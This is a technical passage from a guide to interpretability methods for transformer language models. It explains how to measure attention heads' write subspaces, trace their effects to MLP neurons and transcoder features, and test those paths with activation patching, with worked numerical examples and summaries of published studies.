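The principal components are the eigenvectors of C_write. They would equal the u_k, with variances σ_k², if the source vectors varied equally in every direction, which they do not. Suppose a head has singular values of 3 and 1, and the source vectors vary independently along the two corresponding read directions, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. The head's writes then have a variance of (3 × 0.1)² = 0.09 along the first write direction and (1 × 2)² = 4 along the second. SVD ranks the first direction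 higher, although it carries only about 2% of the variance in the head's writes.

Principal components describe what a head does on the text being analysed, which is usually what the analyst wants to know. They don't describe what it does on other text, and a direction with high variance may not affect any later component.

### From matched prompts

"The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" differ mainly in grammatical number. Subtracting the head's output at "table" in one prompt from its output in the other removes whatever the head writes in both, and most of what remains should concern number. Averaging these differences over many pairs with different nouns gives one direction, and taking their principal components gives several.

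The difference can come from what the head copies or from where it attends. Write A for the attention weight on the noun and w for what the head would write from it at full attention, with primes for the singular prompt:

```
A w − A′ w′ = A (w − w′) + (A − A′) w′
```

In the earlier invented example, the head gives "keys" an attention weight of 0.6 and would write 1 unit of the direction r at full attention. Suppose it gives "key" a weight of 0.5 and would write −0.4 units at full attention. The total difference is 0.8 units, the sum of 0.84 from the change in content and −0.04 from the change in attention. If the head had attended to a different token in the run with the singular noun, the change in attention might have accounted for most of the difference. The analyst can isolate the content term by forcing the same attention weights in both runs.

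A contrast between prompts can reveal the information of interest even when it accounts for little of the head's variance, which neither of the other methods does reliably. It also picks up anything else that differs between the prompts, such as the nouns' frequency or length in tokens. An analyst who already has a direction at the source, such as a steering vector, can multiply it by W_O W_V to predict what the head writes.

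### How much overlap chance produces

To check whether another vector, such as another head's write or a direction that a later MLP reads, lies in a head's write subspace, analysts usually measure the share of the vector's squared length that falls inside the subspace. In Llama 2-7B, each head has 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all directions on average, so 128/4,096, or 3.1%, falls inside any one head's write subspace, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points.

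An overlap of 3% is therefore no evidence of a connection in this model. An overlap of 6% is more than seven standard deviations above chance, so it is unlikely to be an accident, but 94% of the vector's squared length still lies outside the subspace. Chance overlaps look bigger when expressed as cosines. The cosine between a random vector and its projection into the subspace is about 0.18, the square root of 3.1%, which could be mistaken for a modest relationship. Searching over many heads also increases the best overlap expected by chance. Llama 2-7B has 1,024 heads, and the best match for a random vector among 1,024 unrelated subspaces of this size would be about 4.5%. Picking the best-aligned pair of directions from two subspaces is even more misleading, because two unrelated 128-dimensional subspaces of this model's residual stream contain a pair with a cosine of about 0.35.

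The baseline depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, a head has 64 of 768 dimensions, so the baseline is 8.3% and an overlap of 6% is below chance. This baseline is only right if the other vector is equally likely to point in any direction, but real writes point in some directions more often than others. A stricter test compares the overlap with the overlaps for other heads in the same layer, or for the same component's writes on unrelated text.

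### When weights and data disagree

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared the write subspaces of several heads that attend to the previous token. Their model has 67 million parameters, a 768-dimensional residual stream, and four layers with six 128-dimensional heads each. Head 1 in layer 1 has the strongest previous-token behaviour, but it puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices into small pieces and found one piece of the query matrix that was largely responsible for the behaviour across heads. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. They therefore asked whether the heads were all copying the same information.

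To answer it, they computed a matrix G for each head, which is the C_write above up to a constant factor, and took a cosine between the matrices of two heads:

```
similarity(a, b) = ⟨G_a, G_b⟩ / ( ‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖ )
```

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 if two heads spread their writes over the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no direction. Without the data weighting, random heads of this size have an average similarity of d_head/(d_model + d_head + 1) = 128/897 ≈ 0.1427, where d_model is the width of the stream. Bushnaq and colleagues simulated a separate baseline for the weighted version, because unrelated heads can overlap more when the data vary mostly along a few directions.

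The write subspaces of the previous-token heads overlapped about as much as the random baseline or slightly more, and their read subspaces about as much or slightly less. This suggests that these heads share about as much as unrelated heads would. Bushnaq and colleagues use the heading "non-overlapping subspaces", which is a stronger claim, though they also call the effects very weak. The result is still evidence against the heads all copying the same information to the same place, since their overlap should then be far higher.

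Heads 1 and 2 write into quite different subspaces on real text, even though their raw OV matrices are more similar than random matrices. An analyst who looked only at the weights would have guessed that the two heads were redundant. This mismatch could arise if the part the matrices share reads directions along which the text hardly varies. The two measures also compare different things, because raw matrices count as similar only when they send the same read directions to the same write directions.

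The result also depends on the choice of text. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the comparison on tokens that trigger a different behaviour, in which heads attend to earlier punctuation, newlines and similar boundaries. On those tokens, the heads in the layer wrote to somewhat more similar subspaces than random heads would.

### How many dimensions attention uses

Measurements on larger models mostly cover whole attention layers. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) recorded 10 million attention outputs from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured their effective rank, which equals the number of dimensions when all singular values are equal and falls towards 1 as one of them dominates. The effective rank was about 60% of the residual stream's dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the stream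 itself. The gap appeared across the layers, model families and datasets they tried. Keeping the strongest 39.1% of directions in the attention output avoided over 99% of the increase in loss that removing the whole output would cause. MLP outputs needed 95.3% of their directions to do the same.

The 32 heads in that layer have 128 dimensions each, enough to fill all 4,096 dimensions of the stream if their write subspaces did not overlap. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the low rank to the output matrix and suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap. The low rank raises the chance baseline. If a head's write subspace and another vector both lie within the same 1,600 dimensions (39.1% of 4,096), their expected overlap is 8% (128/1,600) rather than 3.1% (128/4,096).

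Even so, a 1,600-dimensional subspace is not small. It is only plausible that attention writes into a small subspace for a single head, and often only for one kind of information that the head carries. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) finds that most heads in the final layer of a pretrained model need fewer than half of their value dimensions to cover 90% of the squared length of their value vectors.

Such figures depend heavily on the measure. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a low stable rank for the queries, keys and values of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If one of 100 directions has a singular value of 10 and the rest have 1, the stable rank is 2, the effective rank is 88, and covering 90% of the squared length takes 81 directions. The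 average vector alone can produce the one large value if the analyst has not subtracted it.

### Low-rank channels between heads

Components can pass information to each other through far fewer dimensions than a head has available. The best-known demonstration is *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), which uses the prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work on this task, called indirect object identification, had found mover heads that copy a name to the output and inhibition heads that stop them from copying the repeated name. *Talking Heads* looked for the directions through which the inhibition heads affect mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9).

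Merullo and colleagues started with the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which multiplies the writing head's OV matrix by the reading head's matrix and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, and pairs known to interact often scored no higher than random ones. They then computed it separately for each SVD term of the writing head. One term of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms, and the other inhibition heads had a similar dominant term. A duplicate-token head, which detects that a name has occurred before, passed its signal to the inhibition heads through two terms. They did not find a comparable low-rank channel for the third kind of connection they examined, in which an earlier head affects a later head's keys.

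In intervention tests of the channels, deleting the highest-scoring term from one inhibition head usually lowered the mover head's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7% to 14%, though it made little difference for head 7.3. When an inhibition head's entire output was replaced with a multiple of its write direction, changing the multiple switched which name the mover head avoided. The direction encoded whether to avoid the first or second name, regardless of what the names were. Terms outside the channel and random heads did not have this effect.

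Swapping the values in these channels between two prompts removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' logits on average, and made the model choose the other name in 35% of cases. A baseline from earlier work gave −8% and 0%. This comparison matters because patching a subspace can create effects that the model's own computation doesn't produce. In a harder task, where the model must name the item missing from a repeated list, Merullo and colleagues set three channel directions according to the position of the right answer. Accuracy on lists of three items rose from 64% to 86%. The directions can therefore control the answer, but the result doesn't show that the model can compute the right setting on its own, because the intervention used the answer's position.

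All of these channels end in another attention head. Ahmad and colleagues extended the decomposition to MLPs. They applied SVD to each head's QK and OV matrices in GPT-2 small, and separately to the input and output matrices of every MLP. They then learned a mask between 0 and 1 for every singular direction, training the masks to keep the model's output distribution close to the original while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. They replaced the parts that the masks removed from OV and MLP matrices with activations from a run on an altered prompt.

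On indirect object identification, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. With only those directions, the model made the same prediction as the original in 77% of cases. On a task that requires a number greater than an earlier one, about 5% of the directions were kept and the predictions agreed only 33% of the time, so a small set of directions reproduces the model's predictions better on some tasks than on others. Learning which directions to keep reproduced the model's output much more closely than keeping those with the largest singular values σ_k, so σ_k alone isn't a reliable way to choose directions.

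The masks test a whole set of directions at once, so they don't establish each direction's causal role, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that treating every matrix separately can hide interactions between components. They tested some directions individually on a pronoun task, where scaling a single direction flipped the prediction between "he" and "she" every time. But neither they nor Merullo and colleagues measured whether an MLP amplifies what a particular head writes.

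Another approach starts from the reading head. Franco and Crovella decompose the head's QK matrix and, for each pair of tokens, measure how much each singular direction adds to the attention score. They discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, because together these terms do not raise the score. In GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer directions usually remain, and often just two or three. The remaining directions vary with the input, so a ranking from the weights alone can miss them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refines the method by testing every earlier component's write along every singular direction, then removing the most influential combinations until the head no longer attends to the token. The part of a write that one reader uses, called a signal, can be much smaller than the writing head's subspace.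 Across three tasks, most of the signals found used a single direction of the QK matrix.

### Whether a head is the right unit

Analysing one head at a time assumes that the head does one job and that no other head shares it. Both assumptions can fail.

Several heads can use the same subspace. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) examines induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, and the previous-token heads whose output they use. Swapping OV matrices among the previous-token heads, or QK matrices among the induction heads, hardly reduced the model's predicted probabilities. Removing one shared low-rank subspace from the attention calculation sharply changed accuracy, and keeping only that subspace changed it in the opposite direction. When heads share a subspace like this, removing one head's write may have little effect because the others still write to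 it.

A single head can also serve several functions. Ahmad and colleagues found that one singular direction of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small separates names from actions, with an average activation of +3.52 on names and −4.44 on action words such as "gave". Another of the head's directions responds to names in general, especially at their first mention, and the direction with the largest singular value responds almost only to the first token of the text. Franco and colleagues studied prompts in four languages and found that the model reused the same heads, but often with different signals for different languages. Pooling a head's outputs over all its uses would give a larger subspace than any single use requires.

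*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. It studies transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. The correct update to the model's estimate of each process is known exactly, and the model keeps these estimates in orthogonal subspaces. Sometimes each process has its own head or group of heads, but heads can also combine to serve one process, or each contribute to several.

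The task fixes only the total that the heads write into each subspace. If the total should be 1 unit, one head can write 1 and another 0, or one can write 3 and the other −2. Studying only the head that writes 3 would overstate what reaches the next layer by a factor of three. The paper therefore proposes effective subspace attention, which combines attention weights with OV circuits to measure what reaches a subspace from each source. This quantity can show a clear pattern even when no single head's attention makes sense.

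Artificial sequences can show that shared circuits are possible, but not how often language models use them. Language models provide some evidence too. The query piece that Bushnaq and colleagues removed affected several heads at once. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of three kinds of sycophancy, finds that the kind with the most compact representation in the stream has no attention head of its own. So a small subspace is not evidence that a single head writes to it.

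An MLP reads the sum of all the writes, so the total matters more for a relay than any one head's share. A simple check is to project the output of every head in the layer onto the proposed subspace. If the chosen head supplies nearly all of the change between matched prompts, it is reasonable to study that head alone. If other heads supply comparable amounts or cancel part of its contribution, it makes more sense to study them all as a group.

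### Choosing the number of dimensions

A threshold such as 90% of the variance is easy to apply, but it can discard a low-variance direction that a later MLP depends on and keep directions that nothing reads. It is better to choose the number of dimensions by its effect. Let P be the projection onto the top k directions and h̄ the head's average write. The analyst runs the model with each of two altered writes:

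```
keep:    h̄ + P (h − h̄)
remove:  h − P (h − h̄)
```

The measured outcome should be the quantity the claim is about, such as the MLP's response along r or the difference between two logits. As k grows, the "keep" run should recover more of the head's effect and the "remove" run should lose more of it. A reasonable choice is the smallest k at which the "keep" run recovers, say, 90% of the effect. If keeping three directions recovers 90% of the effect but removing them leaves most of it in place, the head also carries the information in other directions, or later components compensate for the removal.

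A fair baseline for a candidate subspace is a set of random directions inside the head's own write subspace. In Llama 2-7B, four random directions from the full stream capture on average 0.1% of the squared length of a typical write. Four random directions from the head's 128-dimensional write subspace capture 3.1% if the head uses its dimensions evenly. If it uses them unevenly, the baseline needs to match the variance of its writes. A candidate that outperforms only random directions from the full stream may do so just because it lies in the write subspace.

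The directions must be tested on held-out prompts, because directions found from a small sample always fit that sample. With 50 prompt pairs, 50 directions explain all of the differences, since 50 vectors can't span more than 50 dimensions. The analyst should find the directions on one set of prompts, choose k on another and report the effect on a third. If ten directions explain 95% of the squared length of the differences in the first set but only 60% in the third, much of the first fit was to noise. The analyst can also check the result by repeating the search on each half of the data, because a real subspace should come out nearly the same both times.

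If all the prompts share a template, splitting them at random doesn't test whether the subspace works for other sentence structures. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for indirect object identification clustered by prompt format. The clusters depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on small changes of wording in Pythia-160M. The held-out set should therefore contain new sentence structures as well as new words. If a subspace works for one structure and fails for another, the head may use different directions in each. The analyst should then report two subspaces rather than pool the prompts and raise k until the effect returns.

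## Tracing a head's write to MLP neurons and features

Once an analyst knows which directions a head writes, the next step is to find which parts of a later MLP respond to them. These can be single neurons or the features of a transcoder, a sparser network trained to imitate the MLP. Both methods start from the same calculation.

### A head's contribution to one neuron

Because the stream vector is a sum of writes, the input of a neuron with input weights w splits into one term per write, plus a bias. For what a head copies from source position j to destination position i, the term is

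```
c_j = A_ij · ⟨ w , W_O W_V x_j ⟩ / s
```

Here A_ij is the attention weight, x_j is the source vector as the head reads it, and s is the number by which the MLP's normaliser divides the vector at the destination. w includes the normaliser's learned weights. Summing c_j over all sources gives the head's contribution to the neuron's input. Adding the terms for every other earlier component, the token's embedding and the biases gives the neuron's exact input.

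The analyst records A_ij and s from a real run and treats them as constants, although both depend on the stream. The formula covers only the direct route from the head to the neuron. Components in any layers between them may also respond to the write, and any resulting effect on the neuron appears in their terms instead of the head's.

In an example with invented numbers, the attention weight is 0.6, the dot product in the angle brackets is 4, and s is 2, so the head contributes 0.6 × 4 / 2 = 1.2. If everything else brings a GELU neuron's input to −0.4, the head raises it to 0.8, and the output rises from −0.14 to 0.63. Halving the attention weight halves the head's contribution, so the input reaches only 0.2 and the output only 0.12. The output then rises by 0.25 instead of 0.77, a reduction of two thirds. In a context where everything else brings the input to −3, the full contribution of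 1.2 would lower the output slightly, from about 0 to −0.06.

A large contribution to a neuron's input is therefore not enough to show that the head switches the neuron on. The analyst also needs the change in output, which for an ungated MLP is

```
Δm = Σ_k o_k [ σ(p_k) − σ(p_k − c_k) ]
```

where p_k is neuron k's input in the run, c_k is the head's contribution to it, and o_k is its output column. With s held fixed, this sum is exactly how the MLP's output changes because of the write. Projecting Δm onto the written direction and dividing by the write's length gives the gain, and each neuron's term gives its share of that gain. Projecting onto another direction, chosen beforehand, measures conversion.

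For a gated neuron, the analyst has to calculate the head's contributions to both the gate input and the linear input. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a SwiGLU neuron has a gate input of −0.5 and a linear input of 1 without the head, and that the head adds 1.5 to the gate input and 0.6 to the linear input. The neuron's output rises by 1.36. The gate contribution alone would raise it by 0.92, and the linear contribution alone would lower it by 0.11. The remaining 0.55 appears only when both inputs change, so the analyst can't divide the effect cleanly between them.

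### Heads that activate next-token neurons

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* uses this dot product to study how heads help predict words they don't copy. It examines next-token neurons, whose output weights align with one token's embedding, so that activating the neuron favours that token. The study takes the 40 best-aligned neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and, for each neuron, the 20 of 10,000 prompts that activate it most. A head counts as active on a prompt if the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights is more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads. This score leaves out the divisor s, which doesn't affect the ranking because all heads at one position share it.

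One head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" responds to one head in "debuted at number one" and to a different head in "passport number". In these cases the head supplies the context, and the neuron converts it into a score for a word, even if that word has not appeared earlier in the text.

The general evidence is weaker than these examples. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of when each head was active, then used it to classify new prompts, with an average score of 0.575, where random guessing gives about 0.5. Zeroing a head lowered the predicted word's probability more on prompts where the head was active than on those where it was inactive, and the difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 tested. But the drops were small compared with the original probabilities,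 possibly because other heads do the same job or take over. Zeroing a head also removes all of its effects, including those that bypass the neuron. A more specific test would remove the head while keeping the neuron at its original activation, and measure how much of the drop disappears.

For the Pythia models in the study, the scoring formula also assigns scores to heads in the neuron's own layer, even though those heads can't affect the neuron because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each block.

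Later work has calculated the same product from the weights without searching through text, replaced the neurons with transcoder features, and combined the contributions of all the neurons in a layer.

### Finding context-sensitive neurons from the weights

In a model's first layer, a source vector contains only the embeddings of a token and its position. An analyst can therefore work out what each vocabulary entry would contribute to a neuron without running the model on any text. The attention weights are harder, because they depend on all the tokens at once. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximates them for GPT-2 Small as

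```
A_ij ≈ p_j g_j / Σ_k p_k g_k
```

where p_j is the attention that position j would receive if all the tokens were identical, and g_j is the effect of the token at j. The split is approximate because layer normalisation mixes position and content. It typically assigns about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions, which limits the error in a neuron's input to

```
error ≤ 0.05 × ( largest − smallest ⟨ w , W_O W_V x_j ⟩ ) / s
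```

For example, if the dot products range from −4 to 6 and s is 2, the error is at most 0.25. This hardly matters for a neuron that adds up weak evidence from many tokens, but it could matter for one that depends on a single word with a very large dot product.

The denominator still depends on the text. If a head attends widely and is not very sensitive to content, its denominator is an average over many tokens and changes little between texts of the same kind. Gibson found six such heads in the first layer, measured their denominators on one calibration text, and combined the heads. Their joint contribution to a neuron is then a weighted sum over the preceding tokens, with a fixed score for each vocabulary entry.

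Hundreds of the neurons with at least 20 high-scoring tokens respond to the topic or style of the surrounding text. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" raise its input, and "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it. It did not activate on the calibration text, so a search based on activations there would have missed it. Other neurons respond to code, astronomy or religious writing, and for a few, the highest-scoring tokens are all malfunctioning "glitch" tokens.

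On 1,000 web texts, the predicted contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real ones across these neurons, and left 14% of the variance unexplained. The approximation is worse for texts with unusual numbers of common words such as "the" and "of". In a passage from the Bible, it consistently underestimated the contribution to a religion neuron. These figures measure how closely the method estimates the six heads' input to a neuron. They don't measure how much the neuron's output changes or whether that change matters to the prediction, so the method is best for suggesting neurons to test.

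It is also hard to extend to other layers and models. Beyond the first layer, source vectors contain the outputs of earlier components, so a token no longer has a fixed score. Pythia and Llama use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A head could then give one token more attention than another at some distances and less at others, so attention no longer splits into separate factors for position and content.

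### Carrying a feature back through the OV circuit

Neurons are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, and a single meaningful response may involve thousands of neurons. Transcoders are meant to provide units that are easier to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained them on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Their transcoder is a ReLU network with many more hidden units, called features, than the MLP has neurons. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector d, which it writes in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, and penalises activation so that only a few features are active on any one token.

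The encoder vector takes the place of a neuron's input weights. Leaving out the normaliser's divisor, a head's contribution to a feature from source j is

```
A_ij ⟨ e , W_O W_V x_j ⟩ = A_ij ⟨ (W_O W_V)ᵀ e , x_j ⟩
```

The right-hand side is more useful for tracing. The vector (W_O W_V)ᵀ e is the feature's encoder vector carried back through the head, which gives a direction at the source position. An analyst can calculate this direction once and compare it with every source vector. The analyst can also split a source vector into the writes of earlier features. An earlier feature with activation a and decoder vector d contributes A_ij · a · ⟨(W_O W_V)ᵀ e, d⟩. Only the attention weight and the activation vary with the text. Repeating the step for each important source feature traces the path further back.

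Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this separation because patching describes only the inputs the analyst tests. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames also activate it or whether Polish surnames do so on other prompts. Multiplying an encoder vector by the embedding matrix instead scores every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP, the top-scoring tokens were name endings such as "owsky" and "chenko". Multiplying the carried-back vector by the embedding matrix would similarly list the source tokens that activate the feature through a particular head, as far as their embeddings alone determine this.

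In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, a similar network that reconstructs its own input. The difference is too small to show a clear advantage for transcoders, but the result suggests that training a network to imitate the MLP doesn't make its features harder to interpret.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built on this approach with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph in which each edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The weight sums all the linear routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, including those through OV circuits. To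 attribute the effect to a particular head, an analyst must split this sum by head.

Ameisen and colleagues use one graph to show how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features at the final position that favour the matching initials, and these activate a feature for "DAG". They describe the edges from words to initials as OV circuits "writing to a subspace that is then amplified by MLPs". Reversing the sign of a word's feature activations suppressed the features for its initial, which supports this order of steps.

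However, the edge only measures how much the head's write activates the feature. The graph is therefore evidence for a relay in which MLPs increase the write's effect on the output, but it doesn't distinguish strict amplification from conversion. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to check whether the feature's decoder points in the direction the head wrote.

The same team's graph for "36+59" in Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrates why a relay may need more than one MLP stage. Suppose heads copy both numbers to the "=" position and a feature adds up their contributions. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, because the combined input from the first two pairs equals the combined input from the last two. A single stage therefore can't detect every pair that sums to 5 without also responding to some that don't. In the graph, features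 for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, come before features for the sum.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring model features.

### What a feature graph can miss

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information a head carried but not why it attended to a particular token. In the acronym graph, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. Their interventions also keep the original attention patterns, so they can't detect this effect either. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of pairs of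 features and adds the explanation to the graph. Franco and colleagues also trace why a head attends to a token, but they do so by decomposing the head's own weights.

Transcoders also make errors. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. When they graph a single prompt, they add the missing part of each MLP's output back in as an error node, so the final output matches the original model's exactly. But error nodes have no incoming edges. If a head's write affects the answer mainly through an error node, the path appears to start there, and the graph doesn't attribute that effect to the head.

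Rankings that use weights alone are also affected by interference, in which two features have a large weight between them but are never active together, so the connection has no effect. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active gives more interpretable lists, but it also moves some connections with extremely small weights to the top. A strong connection in the weights from a head to a feature should therefore be checked on real text to see whether the two are active together.

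Transcoders may also misrepresent the damping that gated MLPs apply to most directions. In a stream of 2,048 dimensions, an average gain of −0.3 means the gains along 2,048 perpendicular directions add up to about −614. To match that total, a transcoder with 100 active features would need each encoder–decoder pair to contribute about −6 on average, whereas the strongest damping in real layers clusters near −1. Much of the damping therefore probably ends up in the reconstruction error.

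Features may absorb some of it along directions that are common in the training text. The decoder of a feature that responds to a head's write could then point partly against that write, and an analyst might mistake this for the model removing the head's information. To check, the analyst can remove the same write from the inputs of the real MLP and the transcoder, compare how their outputs change, and repeat this with random directions.

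### Following whole paths through the real MLP

An alternative is to keep the original MLP and assume that each neuron passes on a fixed fraction of its input. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a 1.2-million-parameter model of the board game Othello. GELU(z) is z multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so they fix the factor at its value in the run and divide z among its sources. In the invented example above, the neuron's input is 0.8 and the factor is 0.79. The head gets credit for 1.2 × 0.79 = 0.95 and the rest of the vector for −0.32, which add up to the output of 0.63. But removing the head would lower the output by only 0.77, because the factor would change too. An analyst can therefore use the method to divide up the output of a run, but shouldn't use it to predict the result of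 an intervention.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) applies similar reasoning to entire paths. Its method, Unpack, starts from a token's logit and assigns each component credit for its direct contribution. It then passes an MLP's credit to its neurons, and each neuron's credit to the earlier components that contributed to its input. It passes a head's credit back through the source positions and the head's queries, keys and values. This continues until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. Unpack takes one run of the model, with no gradients, interventions or extra training, and produces a list of named paths with signed scores.

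Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions is unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If a head contributes 1.2 to a neuron's input and everything else contributes −1.1, their shares of the total are 1,200% and −1,100%. Chen and colleagues prevent this by keeping the denominator at or above 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions. In this example, the shares become about 65% and −60%. They no longer add up to 100%, and the scores depend partly on the chosen limit. On ten indirect object identification prompts with GPT-2 small, the recipient's position outscored the second mention of the other name half the time with no limit, and every time with a limit of 20% or more.

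In their most relevant test for a relay, they score each component by its influence on later MLPs. For each later MLP, they calculate the vector of the component's contributions to all neuron inputs and take its norm, then sum the norms to get the score. They then subtract the component's write from the inputs of those MLPs alone and measure the damage, meaning how much worse the model predicts text. In five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between score and damage within a layer was between 0.86 and 0.96. For the equivalent test on later attention heads, it was between 0.72 and 0.86.

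These are good results for a score that takes so little compute, although each layer's correlation uses only about five components, which Chen and colleagues chose to cover a wide range of scores. The test supports using the score to decide which heads to examine, but it doesn't show which MLP responds, whether the response strengthens or weakens the write, or whether any particular path is right.

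The path tests mostly cover connections between heads. On indirect object identification, Unpack gave the recipient the most credit in 97% of prompts with GPT-2 small and in all prompts with Pythia models of 410 million parameters or more. It also recovered three known types of connection between heads. Chen and colleagues warn that MLPs and early heads can accumulate large scores just because many paths run through them. A high-scoring path from a head through an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the MLP relays the head's write, unless an intervention confirms it.

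### Neurons, features or the whole MLP

It makes sense to start with the whole MLP, because an analyst can measure its response to a head's write exactly, without assuming anything about what its parts mean. If the gain is no higher than the baseline and the MLP does not respond along the output direction of interest, individual neurons may still respond strongly, with effects that cancel out. If the MLP does respond, the whole-layer measurement gives the size of the response but does not identify the information that produces it.

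The MLP's response is exactly the sum of its neurons' terms, so the analyst can next rank neurons by how much each changes the output along the chosen direction. The analyst should look at positive and negative terms separately because they can cancel. If some neurons contribute +3 and others −2, the total is 1, so ten neurons that together contribute +0.9 equal 90% of the total but only 30% of the positive part. Neurons are a good unit of analysis if a small group reproduces most of the response on held-out prompts and activates on a recognisable kind of text.

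If the response involves hundreds of neurons, transcoder features may be easier to interpret, provided the transcoder reproduces that response. Suppose removing the head's write changes the real MLP's output by 1 unit along the chosen direction but changes the transcoder's output by only 0.3. The features then account for less than a third of the effect, even if their labels are clear. For claims about one MLP, a transcoder trained on that MLP alone is better than a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers. Features that do the same job also need to be added together. The acronym graph contained three separate features for the word "Digital", and measuring only one would have understated the response.

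## Testing the path by intervention

Weights, attribution graphs and path scores can suggest that a head's write matters because of what later MLPs do with it. To find out whether the model depends on that path, an analyst has to change the write and measure what happens to the output. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build pairs of prompts that differ only in the information the head is supposed to carry.
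2. Choose a continuous measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits.
3. Run the model on one prompt of each pair, with the head's write at the destination replaced by its write from the other prompt.
4. Repeat step 3 with the replacement confined to the candidate subspace.
5. Repeat it again with the outputs of all later MLPs held at their unpatched values.

### Prompt pairs and the output measure

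In the agreement example, the model can run on "The key on the table" as the base prompt and take the replacement from "The keys on the table", the donor prompt. Both prompts need the same number of tokens so that "table" has the same position in each. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching only finds components that deal with the difference between the prompts. This pair can reveal a head that carries grammatical number, but not a head that signals an upcoming verb, because the latter does the same thing in both prompts.

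They also describe a toy circuit in which a head relays information to an MLP neuron. At "Peace" in "Nobel Peace", the head copies "Nobel" from the previous position, and the neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". Patching the head's write from "Nobel Peace" into a prompt of two random words has no effect, because "Peace" is missing and the neuron responds only to both words. The same patch restores "Prize" if the prompt is a random word followed by "Peace". An analyst should therefore change the source token and keep the local token, because otherwise a relay that depends on both will seem not to exist.

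The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is a good output measure because each write adds to it directly, up to the final normalisation. Probabilities are less suitable because raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. This can change which positions seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL by swapping in similar tokens. The ratio it used to express how strongly the subject's last token stood out was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

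A logit difference can also mislead, because the base run usually favours the wrong answer strongly. A patch that merely damages the model therefore tends to lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like a shift towards the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

### Patching the write

Activation patching takes three runs. The first uses the base prompt and gives the unpatched score. The second uses the donor prompt and records the head's write at "table". The third uses the base prompt again but replaces the head's own write with the recorded one, and every later component responds to it as usual. The difference between the first and third scores is the write's total effect.

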